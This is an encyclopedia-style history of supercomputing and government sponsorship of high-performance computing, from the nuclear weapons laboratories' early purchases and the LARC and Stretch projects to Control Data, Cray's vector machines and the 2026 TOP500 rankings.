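# History of Supercomputing and State Sponsorship of High-Performance Computing

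## What makes a computer a supercomputer, and why states pay for it

A supercomputer is one of the fastest computers of its time at scientific arithmetic. Scientists and engineers use supercomputers mostly to simulate things they cannot easily experiment on, such as next week's weather or the inside of an exploding nuclear weapon. Building and using supercomputers, and smaller machines of the same kind, is called high-performance computing (HPC). Governments have paid for most of the largest machines since the 1940s. The usual record of the fastest machines is the TOP500, a list of the 500 fastest computers submitted for ranking, published twice a year since 1993. LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, China, ranks first in the November edition (TOP500, 2026).

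The National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005), a study of American supercomputing policy, defines supercomputers as systems whose sustained performance on demanding problems is close to the best currently achievable. This definition sets no fixed speed, so a machine stops qualifying after some years as faster ones appear. Regulators have had to update their definitions too. In 1994 the US Commerce Department raised its legal threshold for a "supercomputer" from 195 to 1,500 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) because ordinary computers were approaching the old limit. By 2003, according to the National Academies' *The Role of Government in Supercomputing*, a computer costing less than $1,000 was as powerful as one that had cost millions fifteen years earlier.

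### Measuring speed

The unit of speed is the flop/s, one floating-point operation per second. A floating-point number is stored as digits with an exponent, as in scientific notation. An operation is one addition or multiplication of two such numbers. The prefixes run from mega (a million) through giga (a billion) and tera (a trillion) to peta (10^15) and exa (10^18). An exascale machine sustains at least 10^18 operations per second.

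Comparing supercomputers' speeds requires knowing the precision of their arithmetic as well as how many operations they perform per second. Scientific simulations normally use double precision (FP64), which stores each number in 64 bits, or about sixteen decimal digits, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of repeated steps. AI can work with much less precise arithmetic and mostly uses shorter numbers, which take up less memory and need smaller circuits. The ranking rules in TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* require full 64-bit arithmetic and exclude programs that calculate in lower precision and then refine the answer. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) lists LineShine at 7.92 exaflop/s on a separate test that allows this method. That was 3.6 times its double-precision score but placed it only fourth. LineShine has no GPUs, which are chips originally made for graphics that are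 especially fast with short numbers.

Supercomputers also run programs more slowly than their hardware could in theory. Peak performance is the theoretical upper limit, calculated from the hardware's specifications. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of Intel's Itanium 2 chip, which ran at 1.5 billion cycles per second and could finish four operations in each, for a peak of 6 gigaflop/s. Sustained performance is the speed on a real program or test, and it varies enormously from one to another. LineShine has a peak of 2.736 exaflop/s. It sustains 2.198 exaflop/s, or 80% of peak, on Linpack, the test that determines the TOP500 order by timing the solution of a large system of linear equations. On a second test, which uses equations where most coefficients are zero, as in many physical simulations, it sustains 22 petaflop/s, or 0.8% of peak. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), which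 lists these results, still ranks LineShine first on the second test, followed by El Capitan, an American machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, at 17.41 petaflop/s.

The table lists the record holder for each of seven years. The first two speeds are peak figures and the rest are Linpack results, so the early machines look slightly faster relative to the later ones than they should.

| Year | Machine | Owner | Speed |
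|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | CDC 6600 | Livermore and Los Alamos laboratories, US | 3 megaflop/s |
| 1976 | Cray-1 | Los Alamos, US | 160 megaflop/s |
| 1997 | ASCI Red | Sandia National Laboratories, US | 1.06 teraflop/s |
| 2002 | Earth Simulator | Japan's marine and earth science agency | 35.86 teraflop/s |
| 2008 | Roadrunner | Los Alamos, US | 1.02 petaflop/s |
| 2022 | Frontier | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, US | 1.102 exaflop/s |
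| 2026 | LineShine | National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, China | 2.198 exaflop/s |

(Sources differ on the date of the 6600; the National Research Council says Control Data shipped it in 1966.) Every owner in the table is a public body, and four of the seven machines went to Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories that design and maintain American nuclear weapons. Choosing other years would not change this pattern much, because the only company to have owned the record-holding machine since 1964 seems to be Fuji Heavy Industries, the Japanese carmaker, which ran a Fujitsu machine in 1990.

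### How the machines got faster

A computer's peak speed is the number of cycles a processor runs per second, times the number of operations it finishes per cycle, times the number of processors. The Cray-1 had one processor, which ran at 80 million cycles per second and finished two operations per cycle, for a peak of 160 megaflop/s. LineShine has 13,789,440 cores (a core is a complete processor, and hundreds of them share a chip), which run at 1.55 billion cycles per second. Its published peak implies 128 operations per core per cycle. Between 1976 and 2026, faster circuits contributed a factor of about 19, more work per cycle a factor of 64, and more processors a factor of nearly 14 million.

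The industry relied on the first two sources of speed for decades. Smaller transistors switched faster. Designers learned to start one operation before the last had finished, as on an assembly line, and to build vector processors, which apply a single instruction to a whole list of numbers. From 1988 to 2004 the arithmetic speed of ordinary microprocessors grew by 59% a year, according to the National Research Council. The council warned that overlapping instructions could add little more speed and expected makers to put several processors on each chip instead, which they did. Clock speeds, meanwhile, stalled. The council's example of a current chip in 2005 was an Intel Xeon running at 3.4 billion cycles per second, more than twice the rate of LineShine.

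Power and heat are the main reason for the stall. Each operation uses energy, which becomes heat, and a faster clock generally needs a higher voltage, so power use rises faster than speed. Many slow processors do more arithmetic per watt than a few fast ones, but supercomputers still use a lot of power. In 2005 the leading machines drew more than 5 megawatts, enough that their owners had to put up new buildings. LineShine draws 42 megawatts. *TOP500 at ISC'26* (Cozma, 2026) reports that each of its chips has 304 cores and uses 690 watts. By those figures, LineShine has 45,360 chips, which together draw about 31 megawatts.

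Moving data is the other limit, and for many programs the tighter one. While arithmetic sped up by 59% a year, the delay in fetching a number from memory shrank by only 5.5% a year. In 1988 a single operation took six times as long as a fetch. By 2004 a processor could do over 100 operations in the time one fetch took. Makers reduce this delay with caches, small fast memories on the chip, which work well for programs that use the same data repeatedly but help little with programs that jump about in memory. In those programs, the processor may fetch sixteen numbers to use one, then sit idle until the next batch arrives. LineShine's 0.8% on the second test is a recent example of this problem.

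The same difficulty recurs on a larger scale among thousands of processors. In a weather model, each processor simulates one block of the atmosphere, but air moves between blocks, so processors must exchange the values along their blocks' shared edges at every time step. The network that carries these messages distinguishes a supercomputer from a warehouse of unconnected machines with the same total peak performance.

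### Amdahl's law

Even a perfect network would not make a thousand processors a thousand times faster than one. Some of the work in most programs has to happen in sequence. Let *s* be the share of the work that nobody can divide, measured as a fraction of the running time on one processor, and let *N* be the number of processors. The indivisible part still takes time *s*, the remainder shrinks to (1 − *s*)/*N*, and so

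speedup = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

With *s* at 1% and 1,000 processors, the running time falls to 0.01 + 0.00099, or 0.01099 of what it was. The speedup is about 91, so more than nine-tenths of the machine's capacity is unused. Ten thousand processors would raise the speedup to 99, but no number of processors would raise it to 100. For LineShine to run a fixed problem at even half its potential speed, the indivisible share would have to be about one part in 14 million.

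The law is named after Gene Amdahl, an IBM engineer, although his original paper contains no equation. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions in real programs were spent managing data, and that this work appeared sequential. He thought programmers might halve it but were unlikely to cut it to a third, which limited the speedup from parallel machines to five to seven times. He argued that effort spent on parallelism was wasted unless sequential speed rose almost as much.

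Two decades later the argument still made many people doubt massively parallel machines, which divide one problem among hundreds to millions of processors. The best-known reply came from the weapons laboratory Sandia. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson 1988) reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 for three practical programs running on 1,024 processors. Their serial shares were 0.4% to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula allows speedups of roughly 110 to 200. The reported speedups were higher because the problem grew with the machine. People who get a bigger computer usually run a finer or larger problem in the same time rather than the old problem faster, and nearly all the extra work can be divided among processors. If a job spends 1% of its time on sequential work while running on 1,000 processors, one processor would need 0.01 + 0.99 × 1,000, or about 990, times as long.

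This is consistent with Amdahl's arithmetic, because the part that can't be divided among processors is a far smaller share of the enlarged problem, about 0.001%. Gustafson's approach helps users who want more detail, but is much less useful to those who want the same answer sooner. Climate modellers benefit only partly, because a finer grid usually requires shorter time steps as well. Extra processors can divide up the extra grid cells, but the steps must still run in order because each one starts from the result of the last.

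### Why governments buy them

Four uses account for most of the public money spent on supercomputers. Weapons designers simulate nuclear explosions. Intelligence agencies break codes, as they did with Colossus, an electronic machine built for British codebreakers in 1943. Forecasters and climate scientists model the atmosphere and oceans, and researchers in fields from astronomy to materials science use whatever time they can get. For several of these uses, results lose value if they come late, as a storm forecast does, so a government may want one very large machine even when several smaller ones would do more work for the same money.

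Private buyers have never made up much of the supercomputer market. An industry analyst told the National Academies in 2003 that sales of high-end machines in the United States came to about $1 billion a year, of which the federal government accounted for $700 million to $800 million. A company has to pay for the design of a new processor before it sells any, and a supercomputer chip's maker can spread that cost over perhaps a few dozen machines, compared with millions of buyers for a desktop chip. Memory fast enough for difficult scientific programs was technically feasible in 2005, but buyers of personal computers did not need it, and the National Research Council judged that the buyers who did were too few to support the development of special processors on their own. Secrecy narrowed the market further, because defence agencies wrote their own programs and kept many of them to themselves,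 leaving commercial customers who bought the same computers with little software to run.

The National Research Council gives two justifications for state support. The first is that the government is the main customer and needs the machines for its own missions. The second is that supercomputing is partly a public good, because its inventors cannot capture the full value of their work. Techniques from early supercomputers, for example, are now in every laptop. The first justification seems stronger because it holds even if the technology never spreads to other uses, just as a navy has to pay for warships. The second supports spending on research and shared software but gives little guidance on how large a machine to buy. A third argument, popular with politicians, is that subsidies make national industry more competitive, but the council found no reason to endorse it.

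State purchasing has drawbacks. A government that buys from one company encourages it to invest but then has to deal with a monopolist. Spreading orders among several companies preserves competition but gives each less reason to spend heavily on development. For fighter aircraft, the Pentagon commits to two or three suppliers for many years. The council thought American supercomputer buyers could not easily do the same, because they were separate agencies, often competing with one another, that used short contracts in a field changing too fast for them to specify machines far ahead. Agencies could also choose the wrong design, and firms could lobby to influence the choice.

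Government is no longer quite the only real customer for the largest machines. Three of the ten fastest on the June 2026 list belong to companies, two to the Italian oil and gas group Eni and one to Microsoft. Eni's two are the same Hewlett Packard Enterprise models as El Capitan and Frontier, and the US Department of Energy (DOE) bought both models first, which looks like the spillover the council described. All five machines above an exaflop/s are still public.

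Besides paying for fast computers, governments have restricted them and used rankings of them to judge national prowess. The TOP500, a list compiled by researchers, is sometimes viewed as a measure of a nation's technological prowess (Associated Press, 2026), and states have treated it that way. It covers only the systems that owners choose to submit. LineShine had never appeared on it before taking first place. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives November 2026 totals of 163 systems for the United States and 18 for China, which include only submitted systems.

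Restriction means export controls and trade barriers, which a government uses to try to keep technology it has paid to develop for itself and its allies. This is harder now that governments buy supercomputers built from mass-produced chips, which make the machines cheaper but are also sold to other countries. The National Research Council concluded in 2005 that there was no practical way to stop foreign states from building powerful clusters from ordinary components, and that the software for critical applications would be easier to protect.

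## The nuclear weapons laboratories as first customers, 1945–1992

A weapons designer could find out whether a new nuclear weapon would work by exploding one or by calculating what would happen. Explosions were expensive and ended too quickly to measure in much detail. They also became rarer, falling from about 40 US tests a year in the 1960s to no more than 20 a year after 1971. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes in *Knowing Machines* how designers at Los Alamos and Livermore came to use tests mainly to check their computer programs, which they called codes.

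### Two kinds of calculation

Physicists understand the equations governing an explosion fairly well, but nobody can solve them on paper for a real weapon. Designers instead divide the weapon into a mesh of cells and store quantities such as temperature and pressure for each one. The computer calculates how every cell changes over a very short time step, given the state of its neighbours, then repeats the calculation for the next step.

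In the early 1960s, a code tracked about 15 quantities per cell and needed about 200 floating-point operations to update each cell, or 500,000 operations per time step on a two-dimensional mesh of 50 by 50 cells. By the late 1980s, according to MacKenzie, codes tracked 200 to 300 quantities and needed 20,000 operations per cell. Designers were also starting to use three-dimensional meshes. With 50 cells in each direction, such a mesh had 125,000 cells and needed 2.5 billion operations per time step. More detailed physics accounts for a factor of 100 of this increase, and the third dimension for a factor of 50.

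Designers used faster computers to run larger problems, the habit Gustafson described, and chose calculations that would finish overnight or over a weekend. At Los Alamos in the late 1980s, designing one weapon took about 1,000 hours on a Cray. Competition as well as military need drove this demand for computing. The two laboratories competed to design weapons, and neither could risk letting the other get ahead, even when the improvement at stake was only about 10%.

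The other method, called Monte Carlo, began with a game of solitaire. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Computing on the mesa* (2020), Stanislaw Ulam, a Los Alamos mathematician, wondered about the odds of winning in 1946 and realised that dealing a hundred hands and counting the wins might be easier than calculating the answer. In the weapons version, the computer follows one neutron at a time, using random numbers to decide how far the neutron travels and whether it then bounces off a nucleus, splits one or is absorbed by one. Averaging many of these histories shows how a chain reaction develops.

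In a Monte Carlo program, 30% of the instructions can be branches, points where the next instruction depends on a result just computed. Mesh programs have relatively few branches. A processor that overlaps its instructions has to fetch several in advance, and at a branch it may fetch the wrong ones. Hardware that suited mesh programs could therefore be slow at Monte Carlo, as Livermore found with two expensive machines.

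### The first machines

Los Alamos was the first user of ENIAC, an electronic computer that the US Army had ordered for calculating artillery tables but received too late for the war. The mathematician John von Neumann, who advised both the laboratory and the ENIAC project, arranged for Los Alamos to try the machine on calculations for a hydrogen bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller. The starting values filled a million punched cards, but ENIAC had so little memory that the physicists had to reduce the weapon to one dimension and leave out several effects. Fitzpatrick explains in *Teller's Technical Nemeses* that the runs of 1945 and 1946 did not settle whether the bomb would ignite, and that nobody completed a full calculation until the late 1960s. By then Teller and Ulam had found another design that was easier to compute, which the United States tested successfully in 1952. Fitzpatrick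 argues, in reply to MacKenzie, that weapons influenced computers and were also influenced by them.

Los Alamos was unwilling to wait for other people's computers, so it built its own, MANIAC, to a design by von Neumann and completed it in 1952. It stopped building computers after a second model because by the mid-1950s buying or leasing them was better value. Livermore, founded in 1952 as a second weapons laboratory, started with a Univac that Remington Rand delivered in April 1953. A month earlier, Los Alamos had received the first IBM 701 supplied to an outside customer.

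Military demand brought IBM more than revenue, because it helped enthusiasts for electronic computers inside the company justify entering the business. They based their case on defence research rather than commercial accounting, presenting the 701 as a contribution to the Korean War and calling it the Defense Calculator. In *An Oral and Pictorial History of Large Scale Scientific Computing*, George Michael, who worked at Livermore from 1953, counts nineteen IBM machines that the laboratory took, from the 701 to the 7094. He recalls that it chose nearly every large computer because the maker claimed it was the fastest available.

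Codebreakers were the other secret customer, and for some years the more important one. After the war, veterans of the Navy's codebreaking work founded Engineering Research Associates. Of the 55 people in its first technical group, 40 came from Navy communications intelligence in Washington. The company built computers for the organisations that became the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1952, and many of Control Data's founders later came from it. The National Research Council calls the NSA the primary sponsor of high-performance computing for most of the 1950s and judges that the weapons laboratories did not play a leading role at the frontier until late in the decade. Unlike the laboratories, the agency had little use for floating-point arithmetic, because codebreakers had to sift large volumes of data and perform logical operations on them.

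### LARC and Stretch

At the end of 1954 von Neumann proposed pushing the industry forward by ordering the most advanced computer anyone could build. Livermore's designers thought they needed about a hundred times the power of any existing system. Teller and Sidney Fernbach, the laboratory's head of computing, asked for bids and insisted on transistors instead of vacuum tubes. Remington Rand, which became part of Sperry Rand in 1955, won with a $2.85 million bid for the Livermore Automatic Research Computer, or LARC. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the laboratories, set up a formal computer research programme and contracted for both LARC and an IBM machine called Stretch.

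LARC cost $19 million to develop, nearly seven times the bid. It left Philadelphia in early 1960 on five trucks, with about forty installers. Cole, who worked on it as an engineer, recalls in *The Remington Rand Univac LARC* more than four months of installation and repair, followed by seven months of attempts to pass the acceptance test. The finished machine met its specifications, and by Michael's account it ran almost without errors. By then, however, Livermore had an IBM 7090, an ordinary commercial product about half as fast. Livermore went on to buy more 7090s, and Sperry Rand sold only one other LARC, to the Navy.

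IBM had also bid for the Livermore contract, but asked to renegotiate it for a much faster machine. After losing, the company offered that machine, Stretch, to Los Alamos below cost, along with a share in the design. The partnership gave IBM the laboratory's expertise and some legal protection, since selling openly at a loss might have broken antitrust law. Eight Los Alamos employees worked on Stretch full time. IBM's project manager, Stephen Dunwell, later testified that the company had wanted early support from an organisation that could afford the new technology, and that he could not remember thinking any other organisation could provide it. Seidel quotes the testimony in *From Mars to Minerva*.

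The contract set delivery for May 1960, but Stretch arrived in the spring of 1961. IBM had promised a machine 100 times as fast as its 704 and, by its own account, delivered one 30 to 40 times as fast. It cut the price from $13.5 million to $7.8 million and withdrew the machine within a year. The shortfall was much worse on Monte Carlo programs, which ran 11 times as fast as on the 704, while the designers had hoped for 240 times. Stretch could have up to eleven instructions in progress at once, and the branches in these programs kept interrupting them. Livermore had also ordered a Stretch and tried unsuccessfully to cancel the order.

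Los Alamos still got a useful computer in Stretch, which was the fastest in the world until 1964 and the first with enough memory to hold all the data for a two-dimensional weapons code. Designers could therefore revise weapons and retest them within a single series of atmospheric explosions in 1962. IBM sold eight Stretches. Four went to nuclear research, including one each to the British and French programmes. The others went to the NSA, two military research centres and the US Weather Bureau.

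The NSA's Stretch was part of Harvest, a codebreaking system with extra hardware for processing long streams of characters. Harvest began work in 1962 and the NSA kept it until 1976, so the agency seems to have been better served than IBM's other customers. But designing one computer for codebreakers, physicists and businesses gave Stretch 735 instructions, when a hundred or so was common. MacKenzie treats this as a sign of muddled planning. The National Research Council reports the more favourable opinion that experience in balancing two customers' demands helped IBM succeed with System/360, the family of compatible computers it announced in 1964 for both business and science. These judgements are compatible, because a compromise that slowed a scientific machine could still be good preparation for building a general-purpose one.

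System/360 also inherited features from Stretch, including the eight-bit byte, the ability to keep several programs in memory at once, and hardware that stopped one program from overwriting another. Stretch's methods of overlapping instructions reappeared in the fastest 360 models and, much later, in ordinary microprocessors. IBM had already used Stretch's transistor circuits in the 7090, and the rival LARC lost most of its lead to that commercial machine. IBM earned its return on Stretch from products that the laboratories had not commissioned.

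### What an anchor customer did

An anchor customer is a buyer whose large, early orders make a product worth developing. The laboratories could be anchor customers because weapons design took priority over almost everything else, including saving money. Michael puts the weapons divisions' share of Livermore's computing budget at 85% or more and mentions critics who called the laboratory a spoilt rich brat. Livermore also had supporters in Congress. Livermore ordered Control Data's 6600 about a year and a half before the machine even partly worked, when the young company was short of money. It did so partly to keep the design team together.

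The laboratories accepted equipment that most businesses would have returned. The 701's memory made frequent errors without warning. A physicist using LARC would load a program and watch it run from the console, without knowing whether a failure came from the program, the operating system or a faulty circuit. An Army survey, BRL's *UNIVAC LARC* (1961), reports that keeping LARC going day and night took at least 18 maintenance engineers, whom Livermore sent to the Philadelphia factory for six months to a year of training while Remington Rand was still building the machine.

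Laboratory staff also wrote much of the software. Livermore wrote LARC's operating system, and its programmers often replaced the manufacturers' programs because those could not handle the laboratory's large problems. This saved the companies work and sometimes gave them software to sell. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Cray Research supplied a laboratory time-sharing system, which lets many people use a computer at once, to other customers until it had written its own. Control Data and Cray machines also came with a library of Livermore routines for years. This software partly offset the secrecy that otherwise left commercial buyers with few programs to run.

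Los Alamos was more cautious. In the mid-1960s its selection committee narrowly preferred a slower series of IBM machines to the 6600, which was hard to program and came with less support. The laboratory turned to Control Data only after IBM backed out. Cameron's *Purchasing Power* (2017) reports a contentious negotiation between computing experts and users who disagreed about what the laboratory needed, although the laboratory later described a smooth change of supplier.

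The laboratories' influence over suppliers weakened from the 1970s, when purchasing rules became stricter and the laboratories lost their special committee in Congress. The market also outgrew their orders, although those orders did not shrink. MacKenzie estimates that the two laboratories together bought about ten machines of each generation. Nuclear research had taken half of all the Stretch computers, but ten machines were less than a tenth of the 147 or more X-MPs that Cray Research sold in the 1980s.

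### How much the laboratories shaped the supercomputer

MacKenzie concluded in 1991 that the laboratories had strongly influenced what people meant by a supercomputer, but had little lasting effect on how companies designed one. He argued that without them, floating-point speed would have mattered much less as a measure of computers. Businesses cared little about it, and codebreakers wanted other things. Weather forecasters and some engineers did care, but lacked the laboratories' buying power. Livermore also popularised the megaflop/s as a unit of speed. Francis McMahon, a Livermore programmer, collected short samples of typical laboratory programs, and manufacturers everywhere used these "Livermore Loops" to measure their machines.

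This part of the thesis is persuasive, though MacKenzie admits it rests on judgement, since nobody can observe a world without weapons laboratories. The NSA's early dominance supports it, because the agency spent more in the 1950s but its preferences did not become the standard. Forecasters and engineers would probably have pushed the industry in the same direction eventually, so the laboratories may have hastened the change more than they caused it.

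Most of the evidence on design comes from Livermore's attempt to get a computer built for its own work. In 1964 Daniel Slotnick, an engineer at Westinghouse, offered the laboratory SOLOMON, which would have had 1,024 small processors all performing the same operation on different data, a design well suited to calculations on a mesh. The Atomic Energy Commission refused to pay for development and offered only to lease a finished machine. Livermore's staff thought Westinghouse had the best proposal, but the company would not take the financial risk on those terms, and Control Data won with a vector processor called the STAR-100.

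Control Data's engineers could not see the secret weapons codes, so Livermore gave them a declassified sample as a performance target. The STAR ran the sample seven times as fast as the laboratory's best existing machine, exceeding the contract's requirement of five times. But the sample lacked the many data-dependent branches found in real codes. Of several hundred weapons codes at Livermore, only twelve ever ran successfully on the STAR. One staff member complained of having done no physics for seven years while getting the machine to work.

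MacKenzie concludes from this that the laboratories could not say precisely what they needed, partly because of secrecy and partly because mesh and Monte Carlo programs required different hardware. Seymour Cray, the designer of the 6600, did better by building machines that ran both well. He listened to Fernbach and changed some details at Livermore's request, such as how the 6600 stored a zero. In the 1980s, however, Los Alamos asked Cray Research for hardware to help find programming errors and did not get it.

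The laboratories describe their influence more favorably than MacKenzie does. Neely (2014), in *The U.S. Government Role in HPC*, a Livermore paper arguing for continued federal leadership, calls LARC one of the earliest examples of co-design, in which a laboratory's scientists help a manufacturer design a machine. Neely presents such collaborations as the model for later partnerships. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives other examples from before 1992 elsewhere, but they are mostly software, tests and small hardware changes. MacKenzie would accept nearly all of them, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis.

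Three machines that a laboratory had commissioned or helped to specify sold poorly: Sperry Rand sold two LARCs, IBM eight Stretches and Control Data three STARs. Control Data took more than 100 orders for the 6600, on which Livermore gave only informal advice. Three machines are a small sample, and Stretch and the STAR both introduced techniques that later machines used profitably. Still, the laboratories seem to have done more for the industry by buying early than by specifying what they wanted.

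MacKenzie's last claim is that weapons work favoured gradual improvements over radically parallel machines. SOLOMON fits this claim poorly, because Livermore's computer specialists wanted it and the terms of the contract ruled it out. MacKenzie's explanation of the laboratories' later caution is stronger. Every weapons code contains approximations, which designers had checked against nuclear explosions. Rewriting a code for a very different computer meant making new approximations, which designers believed required new tests. Tests were scarce long before they stopped in 1992, so designers preferred machines that could run modified versions of their old codes. Los Alamos bought several highly parallel computers in the late 1980s, but its staff regarded them as experiments and did not rely on them for routine work.

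## Control Data, Cray and the vector supercomputers

The engineer Seymour Cray, or companies he had founded, produced most of the fast machines that could run the laboratories' existing codes. Cray first designed computers at Engineering Research Associates, the firm that Navy codebreakers had started. Remington Rand bought it in 1952, and in 1957 Cray left with William Norris and others to found Control Data in Minneapolis. According to the National Research Council, government users, particularly the intelligence agencies, funded the development of the company's first commercial computer, the 1604. Bell (2014) recounts in *Supercomputers* that the 1604 sold well enough for Cray to start a much larger project in 1960. He moved his team to his home town of Chippewa Falls, Wisconsin, 90 miles from headquarters, to avoid the distractions of a growing company.

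### The 6600 and the 7600

Control Data announced the new machine, the 6600, in August 1963. IBM's president, Thomas Watson, complained in a memo that a laboratory of 34 people, "including the janitor", had taken the lead from a company with vast development resources. IBM announced a competitor the next year but did not deliver it until 1967. Control Data sued over the premature announcement and, by Bell's account, won.

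The 6600 had ten small peripheral processors to run card readers, tapes and printers, which left the central processor free to calculate. The central processor contained ten specialized functional units: two multipliers, a divider, two adders, and five units for tasks such as logic and memory addresses. An addition took 400 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) and a multiplication 1,000, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Functional units in the CDC 6600*. Done one after the other, the two operations would take 1,400 nanoseconds, but separate units could do them at the same time and finish in 1,000. A control circuit called the scoreboard tracked which units were busy and held back any instruction whose inputs were not ready.

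Published dates for the first delivery of a CDC 6600 range from 1964 to 1966. Neely writes that the first went to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, in 1965 and the next to Livermore in 1966. Records of individual machines suggest that the first went to Livermore in the autumn of 1964. The Computer History Museum's *CDC 6600 CPU cabinet (4 of 4)* describes serial number 1, a $7 million machine that reached Livermore in September 1964. Thornton, who designed the machine with Cray, gives October in *Parallel operation in the Control Data 6600*. CERN received serial number 3 on 14 January 1965, so its machine was not the first, and the National Research Council's date of 1966 for the first delivery is too late. CERN's computer was a pre-production model, and the later dates may refer to the finished product.

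Early scientific customers had to be nearly as patient as the weapons laboratories. CERN's 6600 had about ten times the capacity of the IBM 7090 it replaced, but it needed several years of major engineering work, including a two-month shutdown in 1968. The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado tested Control Data's two operating systems in 1965 and found that neither could run more than one of its ten trial programs. NCAR staff started writing their own operating system before their 6600 arrived in December, using an older computer to simulate the machine.

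Cray's next machine, the 7600, went to Livermore in January 1969 and stayed in use until October 1988. Its clock cycle was 27.5 nanoseconds, compared with 100 for the 6600. Cray also pipelined most of the functional units. A multiplier in the 6600 had to finish one multiplication before it could begin another. In a pipelined unit, each stage has its own circuit, so a new pair of numbers can enter while earlier pairs are still moving through. The 7600 ran more than five times as fast as the 6600, although its clock was less than four times as fast.

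Even with pipelining, the 7600 could start only one instruction per cycle, so it could never finish more than one operation per cycle, however many units were free. At 36 million cycles per second, its peak was 36 megaflop/s. By the mid-1970s better circuits could roughly double the clock rate, but Cray wanted a bigger gain. According to the University of Edinburgh, he got it by making each instruction perform more operations.

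### How a vector processor works

A vector is a list of numbers, and a vector instruction performs the same operation on all of them. Asanovic (2003), in *Vector Processors*, uses the loop that takes up most of the Linpack test as an example. It multiplies each number in one list by a constant and adds the result to the matching number in another list. With 64 numbers in each list, an ordinary processor executes 578 instructions, because it has to fetch, multiply, add, store and count for every element, while a vector processor executes six. Since the programmer or compiler has established that the 64 calculations are independent, the hardware doesn't need to check whether one depends on another.

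The numbers then stream through a pipeline. On the Cray-1, the vector machine that Cray introduced in 1976, a multiplication took seven cycles, but a new pair of numbers entered the multiplier every cycle. The first product came out after seven cycles and another came out every cycle after that, so 64 products took 70 cycles instead of the 448 they would have taken without overlap.

Start-up time is the wait before the first result. It includes the time to pass through the pipeline and, if the numbers come directly from memory, the delay in fetching them. It matters little for a long list but can exceed the time spent on useful work for a short one. Asanovic gives the time for the Linpack loop on the Cyber 205, a Control Data vector machine of the early 1980s, as 158 cycles plus 2 for each element. A list of 1,000 elements therefore takes 2,158 cycles, or about 2.2 per element, while a list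 of ten takes 178, or nearly 18 per element.

The Cray-1 kept start-up times short by using vector registers, which were small, very fast stores beside the arithmetic units. It had eight of them, each holding 64 numbers, so it processed longer lists in pieces. A program could load a list once, perform several operations on it and send only the final result back to memory.

Registers also made chaining possible. Suppose a program multiplies 64 pairs of numbers and then adds a number to each product. If the addition has to wait for the last product, the multiplication takes 70 cycles and the addition 69, for a total of 139. With chaining, each product goes into the adder as soon as it leaves the multiplier, so the first sum appears after 13 cycles and the last after 76. During most of that time the machine completes two operations per cycle, which is how the Cray-1 reached its peak of 160 megaflop/s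 with a clock of 80 million cycles per second.

Real programs often fell well short of that because the Cray-1 could move only one number per cycle between memory and its vector registers. The Linpack loop reads two numbers and writes one for every two operations, so two operations took at least three cycles, which limited the loop to about 53 megaflop/s. Linpack ran almost twice as fast once the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, rearranged the work to keep more values in registers.

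### Why the Cray-1 beat the STAR-100

Control Data's own vector machine, the STAR-100, reached Livermore in 1974, four years late. It had no vector registers, so each vector instruction read its lists of numbers from memory and wrote the result back. This made start-up slow, and the next instruction had to fetch the same numbers again. A list might need more than 50 elements before vector instructions were faster than ordinary ones, while on the Cray-1 the break-even point was between two and four. The STAR also required a list's elements to be next to each other in memory. A program that stored a table by columns could process a column efficiently, but had to gather the scattered elements of a row before processing them. The Cray-1 didn't need this step because it could read elements spaced at any fixed interval in memory.

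The STAR's slowness on ordinary code did even more damage. Amdahl's law applies to vector machines if *s* stands for the share of the old running time that cannot use vector instructions. Suppose vector code runs 10 times as fast as on the old machine and everything else runs at the old speed. A program that is 50% vectorised then runs 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8 times as fast, and one that is 90% vectorised runs 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/10) ≈ 5.3 times as fast. The table shows how these results change when ordinary code runs slower or faster than before.

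| Speed of ordinary code compared with the old machine | Speedup, 50% vectorised | Speedup, 90% vectorised |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.95 | 3.4 |
| The same | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| Twice | 3.3 | 7.1 |

In the top row, a half-vectorised program runs more slowly than on the original machine, despite a tenfold gain in vector speed. This was roughly the STAR's position, since it ran ordinary code more slowly than the 7600. The Cray-1 belonged in the bottom row. Los Alamos's evaluation found that it ran ordinary code more than twice as fast as the 7600, and according to Asanovic some customers bought it mainly for that reason. A laboratory could move its old programs to a Cray-1, gain speed at once and vectorise them later, whereas on the STAR they had to be rewritten before they were of any use.

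Cray knew about these mistakes before he finished his own design. In a 1976 lecture at Livermore, he named the STAR among three pioneering vector machines and said, "It's always best to come second".

### The Cray-1 and its first customers

Cray had left Control Data in 1972. The company was paying for both the STAR and his 8600, a four-processor successor to the 7600. The 8600 had run into technical trouble, and the company could not afford to continue both projects. Cray founded Cray Research, which developed the Cray-1 with money from investors, according to Neely. The laboratories had ordered Stretch and LARC before the machines had been designed in detail, whereas Los Alamos received a working Cray-1 before agreeing to buy it.

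Both weapons laboratories wanted the first Cray-1, and their rivalry delayed a purchase. EBSCO's *First Cray-1 Supercomputer Is Shipped to the Los Alamos National Laboratory* reports that Cray Research broke the deadlock by sending serial number 1 to Los Alamos on 4 March 1976 for a free trial. Los Alamos spent six months testing its speed and reliability. *Serial Number 1 aka SN1* (2021) describes the machine as effectively a prototype and says that its work at six sites helped the company make its early sales. The manufacturer carried the financial risk of the trial, a reversal of the laboratories' usual arrangement with suppliers. Los Alamos contributed its staff's time and, perhaps more usefully, its reputation as a demanding user.

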